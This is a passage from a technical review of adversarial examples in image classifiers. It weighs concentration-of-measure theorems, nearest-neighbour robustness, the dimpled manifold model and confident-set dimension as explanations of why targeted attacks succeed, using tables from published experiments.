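A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, is robust on the circles even when the codimension is high. Suppose every point of a circle has a training example within a distance δ, and an attacker moves a point off its circle by a distance ε. The moved point is at most ε + δ from an example of its own class. The circles are 2 units apart, so it is at least 2 − ε from every example of the other class. The label is therefore correct whenever ε is less than 1 − δ/2, whatever the codimension. With 1,000 random points on each circle, we estimate that this guarantees robustness to moves of up to about 0.96 units.

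Adversarial training did worse on a similar task with two parallel planes, also 2 units apart. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained networks against attacks of length up to 1 on 450 examples, placed so that every point on the planes was within 1 unit of an example. Attacks shorter than 1 still succeeded, and they became easier as the codimension rose. The nearest-neighbour classifier made no errors on these attacks.

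The paper explains this by comparing volumes. Adversarial training teaches a network the correct label in a ball around each training example, but robustness requires the correct label everywhere within 1 unit of the planes. By the paper's formula, the balls cover at most about π/d of this space, where d is the total number of dimensions, which is less than 1% for d = 500. Larger training sets helped, but even with 6,498 examples the networks were less robust than a nearest-neighbour classifier with 450.

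This account answers the objection most directly, because it explains how a boundary can pass close to every natural example while the natural examples fill almost none of the class region. It doesn't rely on concentration of measure, and the nearest-neighbour classifier shows that the cause must include the learning method as well as the shape of the data. In the dimpled manifold account, attacks also leave the surface of the data, but that account is also meant to explain targeted attacks.

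On MNIST, the nearest-neighbour classifier was again hard to fool with attacks designed for a network. When each pixel could change by up to 0.5, it labelled 78% of the altered digits correctly, while an adversarially trained network labelled none correctly. An attack designed for the nearest-neighbour classifier did fool it, but some of the altered digits had begun to look like the digits the classifier labelled them as, so a person may have made some of the same mistakes.

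## Attacks towards a chosen class

Shamir and colleagues' first objection was that concentration of measure cannot explain why targeted attacks succeed. They picture each class as a "blob" with most of its points near the boundary, and they expect only one other blob to lie across the boundary from any such point. A small change could then move an image of a cat into that neighboring class, but there would be no reason to expect "guacamole" to be nearby as well.

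The objection is right that the published theorems conclude only that some wrong label is near. But its further claim, that concentration of measure cannot bring a chosen label close, does not follow, and simple classifiers show that it is false for typical points of a high-dimensional space.

### The picture of a single neighbour

Suppose a classifier assigns 1,000 labels by the first coordinate alone, cutting the cube into 1,000 slices of equal thickness. Each slice touches at most two others, so a point near a boundary has exactly one other class across it, as in the objection. But changing the first coordinate by at most 1 can move a point into any slice. The average distance from a random point to a randomly chosen slice is about 1/3, while two random 32×32 colour images are typically 22.6 apart.

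Every label is close here because the slices are so thin. A more natural classifier, like a neural network, computes a score for each label and picks the label with the highest score. For example, a classifier with ten labels could score a random point in Gaussian space with n = 3,072 coordinates by its components along ten perpendicular directions, one for each label. The scores are then independent normal variables with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest score is 1.54, the second highest is 1.00, and the mean of the nine scores below the highest is −0.17.

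- To reach the nearest other class, the attacker lowers the highest score and raises the second highest until they meet in the middle. This takes an average distance of 0.54/√2, or about 0.4.
- To reach a chosen class, the attacker can raise its score to the level of the highest one. Averaged over the nine other classes, this takes a distance of 1.71. Lowering the competing scores at the same time can make the change shorter, but the average cannot fall below 1.21.
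- Even the class with the lowest score is at most 3.1 away on average.

A typical point in this space has a length of 55. Only one other class lies across the nearest boundary, but the remaining eight are only a little farther away. With 1,000 scores instead of ten, the average distance to a chosen class is still at most 3.2.

Shamir and colleagues infer from the success of targeted attacks that a network's classes must be intertwined like a fractal, so that every point is close to all the other classes. They call this counterintuitive and mysterious. The class regions of the ten-score classifier are ten convex cones with flat sides, with no fractal structure, and a typical point is still close to all of them.

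### All classes at once

Because small sets expand, this extends from one classifier to every classifier whose regions are not too small. Shafahi and colleagues expand the set of all points with another label, but their bound for the cube holds for a set of any volume, so we can expand the region of a single label instead.

Suppose a classifier has 1,000 labels and each class region has a volume of 1/1,000. If the region of one chosen label is expanded by a distance of 1.23, it covers at least half of the cube, and if it is expanded by 2.16, it covers at least 99%.

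If we expand every class region by 2.93, each expansion misses at most 1/100,000 of the cube. The points missed by at least one of the 1,000 expansions therefore make up at most 1,000 times as much, or 1% (a union bound). So at least 99% of the cube lies within 2.93 of *every* class region. We calculated these distances from the published bound. The table compares them with the typical distance between two random images.

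| What the bound guarantees | Distance | Share of typical, 32×32 | Share of typical, 224×224 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of points are near some wrong label | 0.47 | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| Half of all points are near one chosen label | 1.23 | 5.4% | 0.8% |
| 99% of points are near one chosen label | 2.16 | 9.5% | 1.4% |
| 99% of points are near all 1,000 labels | 2.93 | 13.0% | 1.9% |

The last distance depends little on the number of labels, and would be 4.1 with a million labels of equal volume. Concentration of measure can therefore bring every label close to almost every point of the cube, whatever the shapes of the regions. But the distance is larger when the attacker chooses the label. The distance in the last row is about six times the one in the first row, which makes the MSE 39 times as large.

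The result is similar for attacks that change only a few coordinates. Using another bound from Shafahi and colleagues, we find that changing about 238 of the 3,072 coordinates of a 32×32 image, or about 1,665 of the 150,528 coordinates of a 224×224 image, is enough to reach any of the 1,000 labels from 99% of the cube.

A polynomial-time search method also exists for this distance. *Computational Concentration of Measure*, published in July 2019, six months after the objection, gives an algorithm that moves a random input into any set S that is not too small. If S is the region of a chosen label, the algorithm is a targeted attack. It goes through the coordinates in order, estimates how much a new value for each would raise the chance that the finished input lands in S, and makes the change only if the gain is large enough.

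The algorithm requires only the distribution of the inputs and a way to test whether a given input belongs to S. The paper also proves that simpler methods can take exponentially long, including methods that test only points within the final distance of the starting point. The guarantee assumes independent coordinates, which photographs do not have.

None of this helps explain targeted attacks when distance is the largest change to any one coordinate (L∞). In the classifier with 1,000 slices, a chosen label is still about 1/3 away, but the greatest possible L∞ distance is only 1. An attacker who can change each coordinate by up to 0.03 can reach only about 60 of the 1,000 labels from a typical point, in any dimension.

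### The theorem of June 2026

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues turned the expansion of small sets into a theorem about targeted attacks, and believe that it is the first such result based on concentration of measure. It uses the corrupted-instance definition, under which an attack on an example of class i succeeds if the classifier gives the altered input the chosen label j. The theorem has two premises:

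- Every class region has a volume of at least V₀, where V₀ is a positive number that does not depend on n.
- The density of class i never exceeds a finite number U.

The proof has four steps. As before, α is the concentration function of the cube, which is at most exp(−πε²) at a distance ε.

1. Choose a distance ε₀ for which α(ε₀) is less than V₀. Any ε₀ greater than √(ln(1/V₀)/π) is enough.
2. Expand the region of label j by ε₀. By the head-start argument for small sets, the result fills at least half of the cube.
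3. Expand the result by a further distance ε. This leaves out at most exp(−πε²) of the cube.
4. A random example of class i falls among the points left out with a probability of at most U·exp(−πε²).

Therefore, with probability at least 1 − U·exp(−πε²), either the classifier already labels the example j or a change of length ε + ε₀ is enough to make it do so. This result holds for each pair of classes, so it also holds on average over all pairs.

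The theorem allows the original class's region to fill more than half of the cube, so it also covers the one class that the untargeted theorem may leave out, as long as the target's region is large enough.

### When the extra cost vanishes

The price of choosing the label is the extra distance ε₀, about √(ln(1/V₀)/π). For V₀ = 1/1,000 this is 1.48, somewhat more than the exact value of 1.23, and it does not depend on n. If γ = ε²/n is the MSE without the extra distance, the total MSE is

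γ · (1 + ε₀/√(nγ))².

The paper prints a looser formula with twice the extra term, which has the same limit. As n grows with γ fixed, √(nγ) grows without bound and the factor approaches 1. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that the relative increase from choosing a label vanishes in high dimensions.

This limit is far away for the changes that real attacks make. The table gives the factor for V₀ = 1/1,000.

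| MSE without the extra distance | 32×32 | 224×224 | 400×400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 1.6 | 1.08 | 1.04 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 13.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 90 | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 770 | 23 | 9.9 |

The MSE of successful attacks also falls as images get larger, so experiments do not hold γ fixed. For the most robust networks, the Euclidean length of an untargeted change stayed between about 1 and 5 units for images from 64×64 to 400×400 pixels. An extra 1.48 units is large relative to such a change at every size.

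The theorem also compares two guarantees, not the actual distances to the nearest label and to a chosen one. Suppose a classifier uses only ten coordinates of the cube and picks the label of the largest. From a random point, the nearest other class is on average 0.064 away, and an average chosen class is at least 0.32 away, which is at least five times as far, for every n. The theorem holds for this classifier because, when n is large enough, any fixed MSE allows a change long enough to reach every label. But the ratio of the two distances never approaches 1, so the theorem does not predict that the measured ratio between targeted and untargeted attacks will approach 1.

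The density bound U limits this result as it does the untargeted theorem. If real classes are as strongly localized as the boxes around them suggest, the result guarantees nothing at any MSE of practical interest. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues acknowledge that their predictions for targeted attacks rest on assumptions that are questionable in real settings.

### How small a target may be

The argument also assumes that no class region becomes too small as n grows. If the target class's region has volume exp(−an) for some constant a, the extra distance in the theorem is about √(an/π), which corresponds to an MSE of a/π and does not shrink with n.

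For the smaller cube where every coordinate is at most 1/2, a is 0.69 and the theorem allows for an extra MSE of 0.22. Moving a random image into this cube actually requires an MSE of only about 0.042, but that is still more than 400 times the 10⁻⁴ that is often enough in real attacks.

However, even a tiny region can be within reach. At 224×224, a change with an MSE of 10⁻⁴ can reach a region from at least half of the cube if the region's volume is about 10⁻²² or more. An MSE of 10⁻⁵ requires a volume of about 1/1,000, and an MSE of 10⁻⁶ requires about 1/6. Smaller images require a larger region for the same MSE. At 32×32, even an MSE of 10⁻⁴ requires a region that fills about a twelfth of the cube.

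Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider a fixed minimum volume reasonable if the number of classes m does not grow with n. They argue that an accurate classifier must assign a non-negligible part of the cube to every class, and that the average volume of a region is 1/m. This argument is weak because accuracy only constrains the labels of natural images, which seem to fill almost none of the cube, and the average can be 1/m even if one region is huge and many are tiny.

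### What networks call random noise

The volume of a class region is the fraction of uniformly random images that the network assigns to that class. We can therefore estimate it by classifying a sample of such images and counting the labels.

In *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and Lee (2022) generated noise images by drawing each pixel value from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the network's dataset. They gave 100 such images to each of four CIFAR-10 networks and 1,000 to each of four ImageNet networks.

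| Dataset | Network | Labels given to noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet40 | cat 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | DiaResNet164 | cat 77%, bird 23% |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet110 | cat 95%, bird 5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet56 | bird 100% |
| ImageNet | BN-Inception | chain mail 99.3%, three others 0.7% |
| ImageNet | DenseNet121 | prayer rug 93.6%, chain mail 6.0%, nematode 0.4% |
| ImageNet | VGG16 | doormat 98.9%, sandbar 1.0%, dishrag 0.1% |
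| ImageNet | ResNet50 | window screen 78.8%, jean 13.7%, four others 7.5% |

The networks gave 1,000 noise images between three and six different labels, whereas the images would have received more than 600 if all 1,000 ImageNet labels had regions of equal volume. Menn and colleagues suggest that a network has default classes for images without identifiable features. On ImageNet these are classes with simple repeating patterns, such as the grid of a window screen. They suggest that cats and birds in CIFAR-10 appear in so many shapes and postures that the network finds no specific features for them.

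The noise is not uniform over the cube, so these shares are not exact volumes, but they make it doubtful that every region has a volume anywhere near 1/m. For VGG16, the 997 labels that never appeared probably receive well under 1% of such noise combined, or less than 1 in 100,000 each on average.

Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, used far larger samples. They gave a million white-noise images to a small network that labels 99.2% of MNIST test digits correctly, and it labelled most of them "8". They could compute an average noise image for each of the other nine digits, so each of those labels was given to at least some of the images. The set of images given each of those labels therefore probably has a measure not much below one millionth under this noise.

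For ImageNet, Borji and Lin tested seven networks on a million noise images each. ResNet101 used the most labels but still left 539 of the 1,000 unused, and ResNet152 left 564 unused. GoogLeNet and SqueezeNet gave all million images the same label. This is weaker evidence about volumes than the MNIST result because they derived the noise's structure from CIFAR-10 photographs, and the images measured 32×32 pixels although the networks were trained on 224×224 ones.

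These results show that the classes do not have equal volumes, but they do not refute the theorem's premise, which allows V₀ to be very small. Even a region with a volume of one in a billion covers half of the cube after an expansion of 2.39. The extra distance would persist as n grows only if the volume shrank exponentially with n, and no feasible sample could detect such shrinkage. For a 224×224 image, even a = 0.01 gives a volume of about 10⁻⁶⁵⁴, and a million noise images cannot distinguish such a region from one with a volume of 10⁻⁹. Neither study tested how the shares change when the same kind of network is trained on larger images, so they provide no evidence that V₀ stays fixed.

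The default classes could be used to test the geometric explanation. If a network labels nearly all of the cube "prayer rug", that class should be the easiest target from a typical point. Classes that the network almost never assigns to noise should be harder to reach. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that some targets need much larger changes than others, but they did not compare the sizes of these changes with the volumes of the regions.

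For each digit, Borji and Lin averaged the noise images that the MNIST network had given that label. Mixing this average into other noise images almost always changed their label to the chosen digit, but mixing it into real digits produced the chosen label only 21% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The method does not look for the smallest change, so it does not measure distances. Still, the difference between noise and real digits fits the suspicion that a result about typical points of the cube may not carry over to natural images.

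### When the altered image must be an error

The theorem counts an attack on an image of a cat as successful even if the altered image really does show guacamole, but the error-region definition does not. For that definition, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore add the condition that, for every pair of classes, the classifier must already mislabel some inputs of one class as the other. They expect large systems with errors across all classes to meet this condition but note that nobody can guarantee it in general.

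The condition is necessary but too weak for a proof. If the classifier labels exactly one cat image in the cube "guacamole", the set of such confusions is not empty, but it has zero volume, and its expansion may also have negligible volume. The argument requires a minimum size for every set of confusions, as the original theorem does for every class region.

The argument from small error rates guarantees a targeted attack only at a larger distance than an untargeted one. Suppose that the cats follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, and that the classifier mislabels 1% of them. At least half of all cats then lie within 2.33σ of some error. If the errors are spread evenly over 999 wrong labels, the classifier calls about 1 cat in 100,000 "guacamole". At least half of all cats then lie within 4.26σ of a point with that label, and at least 99% lie within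 6.59σ.

The longer of these distances is 8.4% of the typical distance between two random cats for 32×32 images, and 1.2% for 224×224 images. For half of the cats, an attack that chooses the error has to move the image less than twice as far as one that accepts any error. But the calculation assumes that the rare confusion exists, and ordinary tests cannot confirm this. The ImageNet validation set has 50,000 images for 1,000 classes, or about 50 per class, which is far too few to detect a confusion rate of 1 in 100,000.

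A classifier could also mislabel cats only as lynxes. Its error region might lie close to every cat, but no change that leaves the cat a cat would make the classifier output "guacamole". Under this definition, the objection holds for some classifiers, and an argument based on the total error rate cannot rule them out.

### Targeted attacks on real networks

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also attacked networks directly, using the datasets from their untargeted experiment and the most robust network at each image size. For each target class, they attacked every test image that neither belonged to that class nor was one the network already assigned to it, and recorded the MSE at which 90% of these attacks had succeeded.

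The table gives this MSE divided by the corresponding MSE for untargeted attacks. The "average" rows use the success rate averaged over all target classes, and the "hardest" rows use the most difficult target class.

| Dataset and target | 64×64 | 128×128 | 256×256 | 400×400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, average | 3.82 | 3.32 | 2.17 | 2.25 |
| VegSeed, hardest | 6.25 | 4.50 | 2.97 | 3.15 |
| Food-30, average | 3.56 | 3.17 | 2.92 | 2.63 |
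| Food-30, hardest | 5.46 | 5.00 | 4.15 | 4.41 |
| ResynthDB, average | 3.46 | 2.27 | 2.52 | 3.90 |
| ResynthDB, hardest | 6.46 | 3.41 | 3.71 | 6.48 |

Choosing the target multiplied the MSE by between 2 and 4 on average, and by up to 6.5 for the hardest target. In Euclidean distance, which grows with the square root of the MSE, even the hardest target was at most about 2.5 times as far away as the nearest wrong label. The researchers examined every pair of original and target class, and report that the target could be reached in practice for all of them. In these networks, photographs are therefore close to every class, not only to one neighbouring class.

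The changes are also small in absolute terms. For 400×400 images and the hardest target, the root mean square change per coordinate was about 3 steps of the 256-level brightness scale for VegSeed, 4 for Food-30 and 1 for ResynthDB. The MSE for the hardest target fell by a factor of 31 for VegSeed, 7 for Food-30 and 22 for ResynthDB as image size increased from 64×64 to 400×400.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues say the falling ratios agree with their theorem. On ResynthDB, however, the average ratio fell from 3.46 to 2.27 and then rose to 3.90. They attribute such exceptions to numerical fluctuations because the changes in these cases are extremely small.

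A change of network is another possible cause. The most robust ResynthDB network was an adversarially trained MobileNet at the two smallest sizes, an adversarially trained EfficientNet at 256×256, and a CLIP model with JPEG compression at 400×400. The rise from 2.52 to 3.90 coincides with the switch to CLIP. On VegSeed, the network changed from EfficientNet to ResNet50 after the smallest size. Only the Food-30 results come from an adversarially trained ResNet50 at every size. The average ratio on Food-30 did fall steadily, from 3.56 to 2.63.

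The researchers tuned the step size for untargeted attacks to keep the changes small, but kept it fixed for targeted ones. This may have made some targeted changes larger than necessary, and the ratios too high.

The extra Euclidean distance that a targeted attack needs, compared with an untargeted one, is a closer test of the theorem. Under the theorem, this extra distance is the same at every image size if the region volumes stay fixed. We can calculate the measured extra distance for the average targeted attack from the published MSEs.

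| Dataset | 64×64 | 128×128 | 256×256 | 400×400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Food-30 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| ResynthDB | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.2 |

On Food-30, where the type of network stayed the same, the extra distance nearly doubled. The ratio fell only because the untargeted distance grew faster, from 2.0 to 5.2. For 30 regions of equal volume, the theorem's extra distance would be about 1.0 at every size. The larger measured values could mean that the target regions are much smaller than 1/30 of the cube, or that the theorem's description of typical points does not apply to photographs. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Each figure also compares two 90% thresholds instead of following individual images.

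The density bound gives a stronger reason to doubt that the theorem explains these results. For 64×64 images, the boxes around the classes imply that the theorem guarantees nothing below an MSE of about 0.58 for an average seed class, 0.49 for a dish and 0.64 for an image generator. At the same size, the attacks reached even the hardest targets at MSEs of 0.0042, 0.0017 and 0.0005, respectively, each less than a hundredth of the MSE at which the theorem begins to apply. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real data or the way neural networks compute.

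## Explanations built to cover targeted attacks

A better explanation than concentration of measure must account for why an attacker can choose the label, without assuming that the chosen class fills much of the cube. It must also work for photographs, which are not typical points of the cube. Shamir and colleagues set out these requirements in a 2019 paper that also offered their own explanation. Three other explanations rely, respectively, on the shape of a network's classes, the way training bends its boundaries, and patterns in the data.

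### Changing a few coordinates

Shamir and colleagues measure distance by the number of changed coordinates and let each coordinate take any real value, even one far outside the brightness range. They begin with a simple predictor in which m flat cuts divide a space with n coordinates into cells, and each cell can have any label. Each cut corresponds to a linear expression that is positive on one side and negative on the other, so a list of m signs identifies a cell, and twenty cuts can produce about a million cells.

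An attacker who may change k coordinates can reach a target cell if some change to those coordinates pushes each of the m expressions towards the sign it has in the target cell. Moving far enough in that direction gives all the expressions the right signs, whatever the starting point or the volume of the target cell.

To estimate k, the paper assumes that the cuts are random, with positive and negative coefficients equally likely.

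- Changing one coordinate pushes the m expressions in a random pattern of signs. There are 2^m patterns, so the attacker needs about 2^m coordinates to choose from, or a million for 20 cuts.
- Changing two coordinates lets the attacker mix them in any proportion. As the direction of the change turns through a full circle, each expression switches sign twice, so every pair of coordinates offers 2m patterns. There are about n²/2 pairs, so n only has to be about √(2^m/m), or 230 for 20 cuts.

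For k coordinates, the estimate becomes n > 2^(m/k)/m^((k−1)/k). It treats the patterns from different sets of coordinates as independent, which the paper says is not rigorous. In a test with 20 random cuts and 250 coordinates, all the pairs together covered about 35% of the patterns, compared with the 70% expected under independence. Coverage rose quickly with more coordinates.

Cuts that are not random can be much harder to cross. With 2n cuts, one cell can contain the points whose coordinates are all below 1, and another can contain the points whose coordinates are all above 2. Moving a point from one of these cells to the other requires changing every coordinate.

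### Following a path through a network

The second half of the argument deals with networks built from ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the input space into many regions and computes a linear function in each. For m classes, it outputs m scores. To turn a cat into guacamole, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Take any input that the network labels "guacamole", draw a straight line to it from the cat picture, and record how the m scores change along the line.
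2. Choose m coordinates of the cat picture and freeze all the others.
3. Near the current point, an m×m matrix describes how the scores respond to the free coordinates. Invert the matrix to find the change that moves the scores along the recorded path.
4. Make this change until the picture enters a region with a different linear function, then compute the new matrix and continue.

If the algorithm reaches the end of the path, the altered cat has exactly the same scores as the guacamole input but differs from the original cat in at most m coordinates. The free coordinates may have changed thousands of times along the way, but each counts at most once. In Euclidean distance the changes could add up to a large distance from the original, so the argument fails there, and the paper leaves the Euclidean case open.

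The algorithm can get stuck at the border between two regions. The change computed from the matrix on the near side may cross the border, while the change computed from the matrix on the far side leads back. One extra coordinate solves this problem, because a whole line of changes then has the desired effect on the scores, and part of that line lies on the far side. The paper therefore estimates that about m + 1 coordinates should be enough. It does not prove that the algorithm always finishes, since the steps could keep shrinking and never reach the end of the path.

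Shamir and colleagues tested the algorithm on a small MNIST network with 256 hidden units and 95.7% accuracy. Changing only the 11 pixels, out of 784, that vary most between training images was enough to make the network classify a "7" as each of the other nine digits, with scores that matched the target's to two decimals. Many runs failed, so the researchers made up to 1,000 attempts. They found no solution with 10 pixels. Fewer than 11 might still be enough to fool the network, because the algorithm has to reproduce all ten scores, while an attacker only needs the chosen digit's score to be the highest.

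### What unbounded pixels contribute

In theory, the argument meets all three demands, since it works for any chosen label, needs only one input with that label, and can start from any photograph. But it relies heavily on unbounded pixel values. The classifier that separates snow from night photographs by their mean brightness is an example. For a 32×32 snow photograph with a mean brightness of 0.8, an attacker can change the label by lowering a single coordinate by 922, even though brightness only ranges from 0 to 1. If every coordinate has to stay in that range, the attacker must change at least 922 of the 3,072 coordinates.

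A ReLU network can also enforce the limit itself, because ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) clips a coordinate x to the range from 0 to 1. If the brightness classifier clips its inputs first, it is a ReLU network with two classes for which three coordinates are far too few, even when the attacker may use any real values. In the algorithm, the matrix becomes zero once the free coordinates leave the range. The paper considers matrices without an inverse extremely unlikely because a random matrix almost always has an inverse, but a network's matrices need not behave like random ones.

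Concentration of measure sometimes requires fewer coordinates than the path argument. For 1,000 classes, the path argument suggests 1,001 coordinates at any image size, while the bound for regions of equal volume gives about 238 for 32×32 images. That bound keeps every value within the brightness range but applies only to typical points of the cube.

Shamir and colleagues also infer that adversarial training should not remove adversarial examples of this kind, since it changes neither the number of classes nor the piecewise linear form of the network. That may be true for unbounded changes to a few pixels, but it doesn't explain why adversarial training makes networks harder to fool with changes that are small in Euclidean distance.

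### Sets of confident inputs

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli look for the cause in the shape of each class's "perceptual manifold", the set of all images in the cube to which a network gives that class's label with a probability above 90%. A plainer name for this set is "confident set".

To sample a confident set, the researchers start from uniformly random noise and repeatedly change the image in the direction that raises the probability of the class fastest. After each step they clip the coordinates to the range from 0 to 1, and they stop when the probability passes 90%. They then measure how many dimensions the samples occupy, mainly with the participation ratio

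(λ₁ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₙ²),

where the λs are the variances along the samples' principal components. The ratio is 1 if all the variation is in one direction and n if it is equal in all directions. A second measure estimates dimension from the distances between each sample and its two nearest neighbours. It gives only a lower bound for high-dimensional sets.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a confident set and about 10 for the photographs of one class. The nearest-neighbour method gave a dimension of at least 500 for the confident sets and about 20 for the photographs. For an ImageNet network, the participation ratio of a confident set was over 130,000 out of 150,528. The paper argues that a set with so many dimensions fills so much of the cube that every image lies close to it. If this holds for every class, an attacker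 can get any label by slightly changing any photograph.

### Dimension, volume and distance

The paper supports this step with a toy model, in which the confident set is an ellipsoid with d dimensions and a random centre in the cube. The average squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is then about

(n − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. Each dimension that the ellipsoid lacks adds 1/6, the average squared difference between two random coordinates. Within the ellipsoid's own dimensions, a random point is about √(d/6) from the centre, and the ellipsoid extends about R towards it.

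For n = 3,072 and radii between 6 and 30, the squared distance in the paper's simulation falls from about 500 for few dimensions to about 50 for all 3,072. (The formula gives only 11 in the last case because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere. A direct calculation for the ellipsoid gives about 52.)

A squared distance of 50 is a distance of 7.1, or 31% of the typical distance between two random points. Real attacks need much smaller changes. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) fooled a standard CIFAR-10 network with changes that had a mean length of 0.38, even though they took the direction of the changes from other copies of the network. Fooling an adversarially trained network required a length of 1.61. The toy model's distance is about 19 times the first length and 4 times the second, so high dimension in this model does not explain how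 small real adversarial changes are.

Under the formula, high dimension alone also does not bring a set closer. If R is tiny, the two terms add up to about n/6 whatever d is. For example, a ball with a radius of 0.001 has all 3,072 dimensions and a participation ratio of 3,072, but its squared distance from a typical point is still about 512, the same as for two random points. The distance falls in the toy model because the radii are large, so the account again relies on an assumption about size, which it was supposed to avoid.

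Dimension also can't be used as a measure of volume. The smaller cube in which every coordinate is at most 1/2 has a participation ratio of 3,072 but a volume of 2^−3,072. A set of tiny volume can still be near almost every point in the cube, as a very thin flat slice through the centre is. The paper sets the ellipsoid's radii to match the estimated volume of a real confident set, but the ellipsoid has about 10²⁷⁵ times the volume of the whole cube. No confident set can be that large, because the confident sets of all ten classes have to fit inside the cube without overlapping.

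The sampling method may also explain the figure of 3,060. Uniform noise has a true participation ratio of 3,072, and an estimate from a million noise images would be about 3,063. A standard network's confident sets are so close to the starting noise that the samples may retain its spread. A result for CLIP fits this explanation. Sampling images to match a string of random letters gave about as many dimensions as sampling them to match "a photo of a bedroom".

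The comparison with photographs is uneven as well. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat with a little noise added in any direction, so the set of all images that people would confidently call a cat also has the full 3,072 dimensions, although the photographs in a dataset vary mainly in a few.

### Eighteen networks

The main empirical test compares 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. The more robust a network was, the lower the dimension of its confident sets. For the most robust networks, the participation ratio was about 250. The squared distance from random noise to a confident set rose from near zero for the highest-dimensional sets to about 600 for the lowest-dimensional ones. Networks trained on ImageNet showed the same pattern.

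This agrees with the paper's prediction, but adversarial training could produce both results without dimension being the cause. This training makes a network's scores respond less to small changes, so the search has to move the noise further to reach 90%. Moving it further leaves less of the original noise and more of the patterns the network associates with the class, which would lower the measured dimension. The threshold is also harder to reach with robust networks because they are less confident even about photographs they label correctly.

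The robustness scores in this test come from untargeted attacks. In a smaller experiment that is more relevant to targeted attacks, the researchers measured the distance from photographs of other classes to the confident set for "truck". This distance was slightly shorter than the distance from noise and varied between networks in much the same way. The result is direct evidence that standard networks have a chosen class close to natural images, whether or not dimension is the reason.

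### A boundary that clings to the photographs

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) try to explain how training brings a boundary so close to photographs. They assume that natural images lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the cube. The surface is like a flat sheet inside a room, with cat and guacamole pictures scattered across it. According to the model, training produces a boundary that lies almost flat against the sheet, rather than the vertical walls one might expect to separate the two classes.

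This happens in two phases. Before training, a network's boundary lies some way above or below the sheet, with pictures of both classes on the same side. Training first pushes the boundary towards the pictures on the wrong side, which quickly brings it close to the whole sheet. Training then slowly adds shallow dimples, so that the boundary passes just below the cats and just above the guacamoles. The dimples can stay shallow because the network's scores come to change steeply in the vertical direction.

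A cat picture is far from any real guacamole picture on the sheet, but the space below the boundary contains a vast number of images that the network labels "guacamole" although they look nothing like it. A short step down from the cat picture reaches one of them. Because the step leads away from the sheet rather than along it, the altered picture still looks like a cat. Adversarial training makes the dimples deeper, so the step has to be longer.

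The model starts from natural images and does not need a class to be large, but it hardly explains why an attacker can choose which wrong label results. The paper develops the model for two classes, where every untargeted attack is also targeted because there is only one wrong label. For more classes, it adds only that the boundaries between different pairs of classes have roughly perpendicular "up" and "down" directions, which is plausible because the cube has thousands of directions that lead off the surface. But the paper does not show why training should place a boundary for every other class close to every photograph.

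The clearest evidence comes from plots of the boundaries of networks trained on points along a line in two dimensions or on a plane in three, which show both phases. On CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell quickly in the first few epochs (passes through the training data) and then fluctuated. But the distance was already small before training, so a large part of the closeness does not come from the first phase.

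### Off the surface or just random?

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel approximated the surface for real images with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short list of numbers and then reconstructs it. They measured how much of an adversarial change runs along the surface, and they ran attacks that had to stay on it. On CIFAR-10, these attacks needed a mean distance of 1.87, compared with about 0.30 for unrestricted ones. Changes along the surface looked more meaningful. For example, one recoloured an aeroplane and shortened its wings, making it more like a bird.

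As in Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's experiment with circles, these results need to be compared with those for random directions. If the surface has k dimensions, about √(k/n) of a random change's length lies along it. If a network's scores rise fastest in a random direction, an attack confined to the surface has to move about √(n/k) times as far as an unrestricted one. The table compares the paper's results with these values.

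| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions of the surface | 16 of 784 | 128 of 3,072 | 3,584 of 150,528 |
| Share of the attack's length along the surface | 27% | 18% | 18% |
| Same share for a random direction | 14% | 20% | 15% |
| Extra distance when confined to the surface | 3.6 times | 6.2 times | 5.7 times |
| Same factor for a random direction | 7.0 times | 4.9 times | 6.5 times |

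The attacks favoured directions off the surface more than expected by chance on CIFAR-10, but less than expected on MNIST and ImageNet. The experiments therefore confirm that adversarial changes mostly leave the approximate surface, but give little evidence that training creates a special preference for leaving it.

The approximation is also coarse. The reconstructed CIFAR-10 images were an average distance of 7.88 from the originals, 26 times the length of a typical attack. The paper also gives a mean squared error of 0.0001, which would imply a distance of 0.55, but even this is longer than a typical attack. An autoencoder with errors this large may not show how the true surface is oriented near the photographs.

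A later measurement also fits the model imperfectly. If the boundary near a photograph is nearly flat, the distance to it should be short in the direction straight towards it and much longer in perpendicular directions. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so a photograph could have nine such short directions, one for each wrong label. Paiton and colleagues found nearby boundaries in up to 50 perpendicular directions, so the boundaries must be more curved than this flat approximation suggests.

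### Patterns that predict but break easily

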